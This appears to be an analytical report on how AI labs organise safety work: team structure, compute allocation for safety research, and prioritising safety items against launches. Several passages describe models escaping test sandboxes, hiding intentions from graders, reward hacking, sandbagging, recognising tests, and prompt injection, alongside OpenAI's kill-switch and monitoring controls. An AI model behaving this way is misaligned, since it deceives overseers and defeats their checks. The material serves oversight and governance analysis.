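The best-documented case of safety and product staff working together at OpenAI concerns users in mental distress. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was still developing better tests for conversations with such users, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan that gave safety work public dates, as product features have. It promised parental controls and the routing of sensitive conversations to reasoning models within a month. OpenAI released an improved model on 3 October.

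OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps. Staff mapped the kinds of harm, then measured them with tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. Engineers then retrained the model and changed the product, and staff measured again. The central documents were "taxonomies", detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and which answers are good or bad. These gave clinicians, trainers and testers a common standard.

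More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, some rated answers from different models, and others advised on the general approach. Besides retraining the model, OpenAI widened access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. A safety team that only reviewed finished work could have asked for these changes but would have needed other teams to make nearly all of them.

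OpenAI graded the results in three ways:

| Area | Weekly users showing possible signs | Estimated fall in poor answers in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Good answers on OpenAI's automated test, August's GPT-5 and the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
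| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

For every million weekly users, those shares come to about 700, 1,500 and 1,500 people, with some overlap between the groups.

OpenAI's headline claim of a 65–80% improvement comes from the live-use column and is the company's own estimate, based on its own definition of a good answer. The clinicians' figures are lower, but they compare the new model with GPT-4o, an older one, so the two columns don't contradict each other. The automated tests use deliberately hard conversations, so their scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

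The clinicians are the most independent graders, but OpenAI assembled the network they came from, and members of that network helped shape the answers the model was supposed to give. The clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this agreement is better than chance but modest. All three methods judge what the model wrote, and none measures whether distressed users were better off afterwards.

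The project's most lasting result may be a change to the release process. OpenAI added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models, so product teams could expect those tests at the next launch without safety staff having to argue for them again. The timing is less impressive, because users in crisis were talking to the weaker model during the seven weeks between the August version that OpenAI used as its baseline and the improved one.

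In later work in the same area, OpenAI developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT notice danger that becomes clear only over time. It also tested everyday answers internally and found that users had no meaningful preference between those written with the summaries and those written without them. A result like this is useful inside a company because it removes one of the product team's most likely objections.

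### Anthropic's Safeguards team

In August 2025 Anthropic published an account of how its Safeguards team works, including a case where the team found a problem before launch. During testing of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, the team concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. It built new ways to detect this use and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. It also added protections against prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a web page or document to give the model new instructions.

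Anthropic then launched the tool. Because the team had found a specific misuse early, it could add controls aimed at that misuse and leave the feature available to everyone else. A reviewer who found the same problem two days before release could probably only have chosen between delaying the launch and accepting the risk. The evidence is weaker than in OpenAI's case, because Anthropic told the story itself, as an example of good practice, and did not say how much spam the controls had stopped.

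According to the same account, Safeguards staff routinely discuss with the people who train Claude which behaviours the model should have. When monitoring finds a harmful pattern, the two groups may adjust the reward signals used in training or the standing instructions given to the finished product. Anthropic also worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on questions about self-harm, and passed what it learned to the training team so that Claude could respond with care instead of simply refusing. OpenAI took much the same approach with its clinicians on a larger scale, and published measurements.

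### The case for integration

Safety staff need to be close to training because many faults begin there. If a reviewer finds that a finished model flatters users, someone has to change the reward signals and train it again. Safety staff on the training team can propose that change while the run is still in progress.

The Hugging Face attack came too early in development for pre-release tests to catch it. OpenAI now evaluates during training how easily its monitors can detect bad behaviour, and it monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their isolated test environments. Staff would find it very hard to do this work from outside the research organisation.

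All of this supports early involvement, which was Chen's stated reason for the merger. But the merger changed who reports to whom, and early involvement does not require a shared boss. The best reason for a shared boss is that Glaese can tell a research group to change its training run, while a separate head of safety might only be able to ask. If she takes safety seriously, this could work faster and better than negotiation between two departments.

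### The case for separation

If she doesn't, or if she is under pressure to deliver a model, the same authority can work against safety. She could settle a conflict between a test and a training schedule inside her own department, and the chief executive might never learn of it. When separate executives run safety and research, a serious disagreement has to go to someone above them both. This takes more time, but the person with the final say hears the objection.

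Separation also keeps people from grading their own work. An engineer who has spent two months on a classifier is poorly placed to judge whether it is good enough, however honest she is. This sort of worry is behind California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which, ITPro reports, alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

However, a separate team is easy to close. Adnkronos lists three that OpenAI had already dissolved: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Mission Alignment had seven employees and existed to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, so its closure is weak evidence about how OpenAI checks a launch. But a chief executive who can dissolve a team has power over it, regardless of its formal reporting line. Outsiders at least notice when a named team disappears, whereas they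 would probably never know if three embedded specialists gradually moved to feature work.

OpenAI has also built some separation into its software, which may be harder to erode than a reporting line. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced in November. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that number is still authorised. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room rejects all further requests from the job, and the model stops responding within 35 seconds. Control Room also rejects all requests if it fails.

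OpenAI put this control in the shared software that runs its models because individual teams' research code changes too often to be relied on for a critical protection. Researchers are still in charge of their experiments. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough. The value of that rule depends on who approves the safety case, because if the researcher's own manager does, the software enforces a decision that wasn't made independently.

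### Signs that an arrangement is failing

A lab should be able to say immediately who is responsible for each major danger. OpenAI did not publicly name the executive in charge of its preparedness work until it rebutted the Financial Times. Jain was described as "interim" head of safety systems in July and "our head of safety" in August, without a public explanation of whether the job had changed. Neither fact proves that anything was wrong inside the company, but the gaps would be more worrying if they lasted a year.

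Outsiders can also check whether a lab adds tests before or after harm occurs. Every lab will sometimes add a test after a failure, as OpenAI did for emotional reliance. But if a lab adds nearly all its new tests this way, its safety staff probably hear about products too late or lack the time to look ahead. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, calls the company's whole approach reactive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

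Safety reviews should sometimes change a release. If a company releases every model on the planned date with the planned features, it is more likely that its reviewers have no influence than that its early work is superb. By this test, OpenAI looked better in late 2026 than its critics might expect, because it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Smaller changes also count, such as releasing a model to fewer users at first or adding a feature a month after the rest.

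Departures of safety staff get the most press attention, but the reasons for them are hard to determine. OpenAI lost its heads of safety and ethics within weeks of each other. ETV Bharat reported that the company was also losing commercial leaders, including its chief revenue officer, so general upheaval before a stock market listing could partly explain the safety and ethics departures.

Changes in how a lab measures safety are easy to miss. OpenAI warned that its later figures on distress may not be comparable with those from October 2025, because its definitions and tools will improve. That is a fair reason, but outsiders then can't tell whether a better figure comes from a safer model or a more lenient test. A lab can address this with fairly little extra work by running the old test alongside the new one for at least one release and publishing both results.

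## Dividing compute between capability and safety

A safety team can attend every product meeting and still be unable to do its research, because large experiments need chips that other teams also want. A frontier lab divides its chips among inference (serving customers), capability research (including training the next model), and safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a theoretical paper on pacing AI, uses this three-way split and counts alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as safety research.

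A lab can move chips between safety research, capability research and serving customers fairly easily. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The total is harder to change quickly, because Anthropic signs multi-year commitments for most of its compute well before using it. So in any one quarter, extra chips for safety mostly have to be taken from serving customers or from capability research.

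In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity for new projects, called "flex" compute. One safety team that went through this process had received a public promise from the company.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control future AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

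*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that amount. They said its regular quarterly budget was far smaller and that senior managers routinely refused its "flex" requests for extra compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

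One source told Kahn that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute coming in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team after ten months. A pledge that lets a company provide very little compute for the first three years is of little use to people planning experiments.

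Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute problems grew after that, although another said the problems had existed since the beginning. The sources said that without Sutskever, the team had no one with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of compute.

Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was closing the team, which had about 25 people, and moving them to other work.

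OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. In the remarks Kahn quotes, they don't address the 20%.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they said they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. But there were several of them, and Leike complained about compute under his own name. It is fairly safe to conclude that the team got much less than it expected. It is less clear why managers refused the requests, since neither McGrew nor Murati gave Kahn their side. The managers may have thought the experiments weren't worth the chips, or had too few chips for the next product.

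### What happens to a fixed amount

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share of compute would have shrunk as the total grew, because the 20% referred to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If total compute then grew fivefold, the pledged amount would be 4% of the new total. If OpenAI had meant 5% a year, the yearly amount would be 1% of the new total.

Gan reports that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At that rate, spending would grow fivefold in about 14 months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

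A lab can do more safety work even as the share of compute it gives to safety falls. If that share went from 20% of 100 units to 6% of 500, safety compute would rise from 20 units to 30. Whether 30 is enough depends on the research. A team that studies the inner workings of small models may hardly notice the falling share, while one that has to repeat its experiments on each new flagship model needs a compute budget that grows with the models.

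### Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 5–10%

Anthropic published a figure for its safety compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of its AI research and development compute went to safety work, which included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share was 12% when Anthropic counted only the research compute that AI agents were directing.

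The denominator leaves out the chips that serve customers. To convert the figure into a share of everything, multiply it by R&D's share of the total:

safety share of all compute = safety share of R&D compute × R&D share of all compute

If a hypothetical lab uses 60% of its compute for R&D, 6% of R&D compute is 3.6% of the lab's total. If R&D took 75%, the same 6% would be 4.5% of the total.

Anthropic's method probably understates the safety share. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human experts than on chips. For example, an interpretability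 team of 50 people might use less compute in a month than one large training run uses in a day.

A single week is also a small sample. If a big training run happened to start that Monday, R&D compute would jump and safety's share would fall, even if safety researchers kept all their chips. The only count for July is Anthropic's own. The company plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would help, and to have outside evaluators inside the company monitor numbers like these.

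Reporters misstated the figure almost as soon as they picked it up. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". This wording presents a share of R&D as a share of all compute, and alignment research as monitoring. It also presents two measurements of different things as a single range.

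OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret, and comparing it with Anthropic's doesn't show which company does more. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has said that the company shifted 5–10% of its compute towards safety. He described a change in allocation, whereas Anthropic reported a level. If Chen meant 5–10% of all OpenAI's compute, the shift alone could be larger than Anthropic's entire safety research budget. If he meant R&D compute, and R&D were 60% of the total, the shift would be 3–6% of the total. It also matters whether "safety" includes monitoring, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company's new monitoring increases compute use by about that much.

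Targets from outside the labs have the same problem. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D budgets, as Gan notes. Because a budget can include salaries, a lab could come much closer to spending a third of its budget on safety than to using a third of its chips for it.

### Proposals for a common count

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommended that companies track how they distribute their compute, which they considered relatively straightforward. They suggested that governments collect the figures confidentially and that outside groups make estimates from public sources. Epoch AI already makes some of these estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which covers five developers. Epoch AI counts the compute each developer uses for research, training and inference,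 including rented compute, but the totals don't separate safety research from capability research.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and let third parties verify it (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Auditors would check that the compute they can see matches the company's claims and that the company has no hidden compute. Lifland wants verification mainly as a way to slow AI progress. Without it, a company could promise to delay a training run and then do the work on unmonitored chips.

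*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its split of compute between capability and non-capability work. The company would first log every job with its owner, chip type and running time. It would also log the code and data for research jobs, and the amount of text processed for customers' requests. It would convert usage on different chips into one unit, and then AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into the two categories. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects. These projects would be drawn at random, weighted by compute, so a large project with a misleading label would have a good chance of appearing. An auditor would check the report.

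Their invented example compares a lab at normal speed with one that has deliberately slowed down:

| Use of compute | Normal | Slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

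If all the "other R&D" is safety research, the lab in the "normal" column could truthfully say that safety gets 4% of its total compute, 6% of its R&D compute, or 8% of its total compute if it includes the classifiers. The lab would have an incentive to publicize the 8% figure.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that capping capability compute at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. They say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal and that a year would probably not be enough.

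### Alignment work that also improves capability

Suppose engineers train a model to admit when it is unsure of an answer. This improves safety because users see fewer confident falsehoods. It also makes the model better at long research tasks, because it stops building on its own guesses. Dean and Larsen would count all the compute used for this training as capability, since their category includes any work with a positive effect on capability. Anthropic also counts work that helps both equally as capability, but under its method a project that mostly helped safety could presumably count as safety. The two methods could therefore give different safety totals for the same lab in the same week.

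The strict rule is harder to cheat. If a small safety benefit were enough to stop a job from counting as capability work, every training team would soon find one. But when capability compute is capped, the strict rule also counts dual-purpose alignment work against the cap, so that work competes with the lab's next model for compute. A research lead with a release to finish might drop the alignment work first, even though it may be some of the most useful safety research the lab does.

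Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability work than leave real capability work uncounted. They also want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in much the same way, and they treat work that uses very little compute as negligible. The simplest definition that meets their requirements would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject it because they think a company should be free to spend its remaining compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

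Product work can also be hard to classify. A customer's coding session is ordinary service at first but becomes part of capability research if the company later trains on it, so Dean and Larsen list such sessions separately. Dangerous-capability tests pose a similar problem, since the safety team can use the results to spot a model's hacking skills, and the training team can use them to learn which of its methods improved those skills.

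Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. Such a company could run research on outside chips or mislabel it, perhaps without anyone telling a direct lie. They argue that with extra measures auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error would hardly matter for a policy that cuts capability work from 66% to 20%, counting the customer sessions used for training. But it would be larger than the entire 4% for other R&D in the "normal" column, so the audit might be too imprecise to show whether a lab had kept a modest promise to its safety team.

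They also want false reports to have consequences. Companies would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then later move them into financial statements or filings with a regulator. A chief executive who could be liable for the figure would have good reason to find out how staff arrived at it.

### Who should give up the compute

A lab that decides to do more safety research must choose whether to take the chips from customers or from capability research. Gan built a mathematical model of this choice during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In the model, a regulator sets the lab's compute allocation to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can cut service to customers only by a limited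 amount and can't delay any capability milestone by more than 12 months.

At the start, capability research has a share x = 50%, safety research s = 5% and customers i = 45%. Total compute, K, doubles every six months. F measures capability, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and S measures accumulated safety knowledge. The main equations, with Gan's baseline numbers, are:

speed of capability progress = φ(F) × √(xK)

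safety knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s / 5%)]

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

In the first equation, φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by about 29%, not 50%. The lab finishes in 18 months at full speed and in 22.1 months with half the research share, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

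In the second equation, safety compute also has diminishing returns. Half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn by studying models already in use. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. At the normal rate, eight months of learning halves all later danger.

In the third equation, h(F) is the risk of having a model of a given capability around for another month, and k(F) is the risk of taking the next step up in capability. Slower progress adds months of exposure but also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the most capable models arrive. H is the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

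Gan also uses a square root to measure customers' losses, so each additional chip taken from them does more harm than the last. In the main case, customers can give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period. If all the compute this frees goes to safety at a constant rate, safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8% and customers' share falls to 35.2%.

From there, taking the next unit of compute from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers, because it also gives more time. But it makes customers wait longer for the finished technology, and how much service they lose by waiting depends on what happens to the research chips afterwards. If customers can use all of those chips once the takeoff period ends, taking compute from research removes 0.062 units of danger for each unit of service customers lose, compared with 0.084 for taking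 it from customers. If customers can use none of them, the figure for research rises to 0.111, while the figure for customers stays the same because taking their chips delays nothing. The two figures are equal when customers end up with 63.5% of all compute.

Some labs may already devote more than 64% of their compute to research. When research has a very large share, losing a little of it causes less delay, and above 64% research becomes the better source of compute even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as putting at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers, but this doesn't establish that Anthropic is above the threshold. That spending can include free users and the company's own everyday use of Claude, neither of which is research. Gan's own inputs also put the most that paying customers could account for at 27–38%, and at the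 top of that range everything else would come to 62%, just below the threshold.

A larger sacrifice also strengthens the case for taking compute from research, because each further cut affects customers more. If the limit on lost service were 34.5%, taking compute from research would do less harm, whatever customers could do with the freed chips.

Gan finds that safety should get more of its compute early, because safety knowledge gained early reduces risk from then on, while customers get more out of each chip later, when models are better. With this timing, taking compute only from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Allowing cuts to research as well lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. If OpenAI had intended to deliver most of its Superalignment compute in the fourth year, its schedule would have been the opposite of the one Gan's findings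 support.

The 75% starting risk, the 18 months and the judgement that extra safety work could lower the risk to 40% all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from Gan. Gan treated that extra work as a 12-month pause, and this choice determines how productive safety research is in the model. Gan also tried a starting risk of 25%, which fell to 14%. The policy roughly halves H in both cases, but this is weak support for the result because Gan assumed that a pause would reduce the risk by the same proportion in each.

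Gan's other assumptions matter at least as much to someone running a company. Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period and, in the main case, that safety knowledge never goes out of date. The model represents a rival only as the 12-month deadline, so the rival never reacts to what the lab does. Finance staff at a real lab would object first to the treatment of revenue. The model contains no prices and takes the growth of compute as given, so taking chips from customers loses the lab no revenue and doesn't reduce how much compute it can buy next year.

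Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing each side's share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability. In practice, alignment work often does. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see what every chip is used for and that the lab obeys, so the allocation could not work as planned until auditors could tell safety research from capability research.

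## Ranking safety items against features and release dates

A safety team with enough chips still has to get its work into a release plan. It usually wants to do more than the time allows, so someone has to decide which items can delay the launch and which can wait. People make that decision more honestly in the first weeks of a project than in the last, when a bad test result may come in just as the launch is due.

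### Three classes of safety item

A team six weeks from launching a coding agent that browses the web and runs commands on a customer's computer can sort its safety items into three classes. The team must finish *blocking* items before training or launch can proceed. It measures *tracked* items and reports the results to decision-makers, but a poor result doesn't stop the release by itself. It leaves *scheduled* items for later, each with an owner and a date.

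| Item | Class | Reason | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the training environment off from the internet | Blocking, before training | The model could do harm before anyone has tested it | Many contained runs might justify limited access |
| Resist instructions hidden in web pages | Blocking, before launch | One bad page could delete a customer's files | If customers approve every command, the team could accept a weaker score |
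| Answer harmless security questions | Tracked | A false refusal is annoying but easy to correct | Refusals that stop customers from repairing a live attack |
| Report honestly what the agent did | Tracked | The test is new, and nobody knows which scores predict trouble | Proof that low scores go with damage the agent hid |
| Detect deception from the model's internal activity | Scheduled | The research may take a year and may fail | A prototype that catches cases other tests miss |

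An item belongs in the blocking class if the release could cause serious harm that the company couldn't undo, even if nobody has a good test for the danger. Without a good test, the team can make the release depend on a condition it can check, such as whether it has limited the agent to 500 known customers.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sorts severe dangers in a similar way. Its "Tracked Categories" are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, for which OpenAI has mature tests. Despite the name, results in these categories can stop a launch. The High level blocks deployment until safeguards are adequate, and the Critical level blocks development too. OpenAI puts other dangers in "Research Categories" while it works out how they could cause harm and how to test for them. These include sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on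 a test. Sandbagging fits awkwardly in a class that blocks nothing, because a model that can do it makes the tests in the Tracked Categories less reliable.

An item should move up a class when there is an incident or near miss, a result close to a danger threshold, a plan to give many more people access, or a failure of another protection the team relied on. OpenAI moved honesty and personality problems up this way after its GPT-4o update made the model too flattering. Moving an item down should require stronger evidence, such as repeated tests by people who tried hard to make the model fail, or proof that a second safeguard covers the same harm. An approaching launch date makes an item harder to finish but doesn't reduce the danger, so it isn't a reason to change the item's class. If the company wants to launch anyway, it should leave the item in its class and record an exception approved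 by whoever makes the release decision.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically test during training, before deployment and after deployment. New evidence can therefore arrive at any stage. Scheduled safety items need a trigger as well as a date. A team is less likely to forget an item due "before the agent can read email" than one due "next quarter", when it will have new features to build.

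### Why a common product score ranks rare harms low

Product managers often rank work with a formula known as RICE, which came from the software company Intercom:

score = reach × impact × confidence ÷ effort

RICE, a general tool of the software industry, rates proposed work on reach, impact, confidence and effort. Reach is how many people a change affects in a given period. Impact is the effect on each person, usually rated from 0.25 (minimal) to 3 (massive). Confidence is a fraction showing how sure the team is of its estimates, and effort is the number of person-months the work takes. The public record doesn't show whether frontier labs use RICE to rank safety work.

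Suppose one team wants to improve a chatbot's voice mode for 10 million people, and another wants to stop the chatbot from encouraging dangerous delusions in about 5,000 people. Each job would take ten person-months.

Voice mode: 10,000,000 × 1 × 0.8 ÷ 10 = 800,000

Safety fix: 5,000 × 3 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 750

The voice feature scores over 1,000 times higher than the safety item. If the safety team were completely confident, the safety item's score would rise to 1,500. If the team could finish in a week, with the original confidence, the item would score about 30,000, still far below the voice feature.

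Much of the trouble comes from the impact scale, which stops at 3. A fix that saves a life gets the same impact rating as a feature that users love. The two jobs' overall scores would tie only if the safety fix had an impact of 3,200. Reach is also a problem because it usually counts users, and the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the product.

The confidence term is also a problem, though a less obvious one. It lowers an item's score when the team is unsure of its estimates. That makes sense for a feature, where low confidence is a good reason to wait because the team might waste ten months. But the team has little data on a rare danger because the harm is rare, and the true harm could as easily be larger than the estimate as smaller.

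A manager could extend the impact scale into the thousands, but then the ranking would depend almost entirely on the number someone assigned to a death. It makes more sense to put blocking items on the roadmap first and use the score to rank the rest. Even then, a team should compare tracked and scheduled safety items mainly with one another.

### What a four-week delay is worth

Expected cost reflects severity better because it has no upper limit. Suppose a product has a 5% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. A safeguard would halve that chance but delay the product by four weeks, at a cost of $3 million a week.

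Value of the safeguard: 5% × ½ × $500 million = $12.5 million a year

Cost of the delay: 4 × $3 million = $12 million

The delay wins by half a million dollars, a tiny margin given how rough the inputs are. The 5% matters most, because it is the hardest to know:

| Yearly chance of harm without the safeguard | Value of halving it | Gain or loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.25 million | −$10.75 million |
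| 1% | $2.5 million | −$9.5 million |
| 4.8% | $12 million | 0 |
| 5% | $12.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| 10% | $25 million | +$13 million |
| 20% | $50 million | +$38 million |

Experience does little to settle whether the yearly risk is 1% or 5%, because a product will probably go three years without the harm in either case. The chance is 97% at a 1% yearly risk and 86% at a 5% yearly risk.

The calculation also assumes that a product launched without the safeguard will go a full year without it. If the team could launch now and add the safeguard four weeks later, waiting would avoid only four weeks of risk, worth about $1.9 million. That is a strong argument for launching now, provided that the team finishes the safeguard on time and the harm is no more likely in the first month than later. The argument fails if attackers are waiting for launch day, or if the company is releasing the model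 for anyone to download, because it can't take the files back.

The answer also depends on whose losses the manager counts. If people outside the company would bear four-fifths of the $500 million, the safeguard is worth only $2.5 million a year to the company, and a manager who counts only the company's losses will not delay the launch. The estimated cost of delay can also be too high. If half of the customers would sign up four weeks later anyway, the company loses $6 million instead of $12 million.

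Expected cost is a useful check when a company can roughly price the harm. For a harm such as thousands of deaths, both the probability and the price are mostly guesses, so it is safer to take the safety item out of the ranking and make it a condition of going ahead.

### Anthropic's public safety goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says that many of these goals need people from different departments. It hopes that publishing them will be a "forcing function" that makes those people coordinate and prioritize the work. For example, a safeguards manager who needs two engineers from another department can point to a published goal.

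Anthropic believes that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did this in the past for its ASL-3 protections, which are security measures and misuse controls for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. This is plausible, but a firm rule backed those protections, and most of the roadmap's goals have no such rule. GovAI quotes Anthropic's description of the goals as "ambitious but achievable", and itbb points out in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that they are nonbinding.

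The policy keeps some preconditions. According to GovAI, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. For a model that could automate research and development, it commits to pursuing the relevant roadmap goals. A team can truthfully say for years that it is pursuing a goal, so the second commitment gives a safety manager much weaker grounds for delaying an imminent launch.

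In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals, which were to launch a set of "moonshot" research projects and to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are easier to complete on time than making a model safer. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way, which will better test whether the roadmap changes what people work on.

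### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety documentation during frontier training is closer to a precondition than to an item ranked against features. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as covering one particular use of a system, not the system in general.

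Under RICE, a team that can't show how likely a danger is gets a lower confidence figure, and its fix moves down the list. A safety case reverses the effect of missing evidence, because the people who want to train the model have to show that the danger is low enough, and training stops if they can't.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the safeguards OpenAI would use when training models. To keep the model from learning bad habits, developers would remove flawed training tasks and avoid rewarding reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. Developers would attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. A live monitoring system would alert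 a staff member and automatically pause the run before it led to harm.

OpenAI also wants developers to measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test and to set specific "blocking thresholds", so that the metric can block a release instead of only being tracked. Choosing the number is hard because a model that recognises more tests may be more deceptive or may just be better at noticing things. Either way, the results of the other checks may no longer show how the model behaves in real use.

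Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise tie a safety case to a given context. A good case for training a model in an isolated environment therefore does little to show that it is safe to sell to a million people. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult, because each more capable model behaves in new and complex ways. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

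In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that even full adoption of the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than existing practice. He also thought OpenAI's release cycle had become too fast. A fast cycle could undermine safety cases in particular, because a team that has to write one every month will be tempted to copy most of the last one.

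### A threshold that rested on 16 people

Both approaches depend on someone judging whether a model has become dangerous enough for the strict rules to apply. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and development. The model scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show how far it was from the threshold. The survey asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

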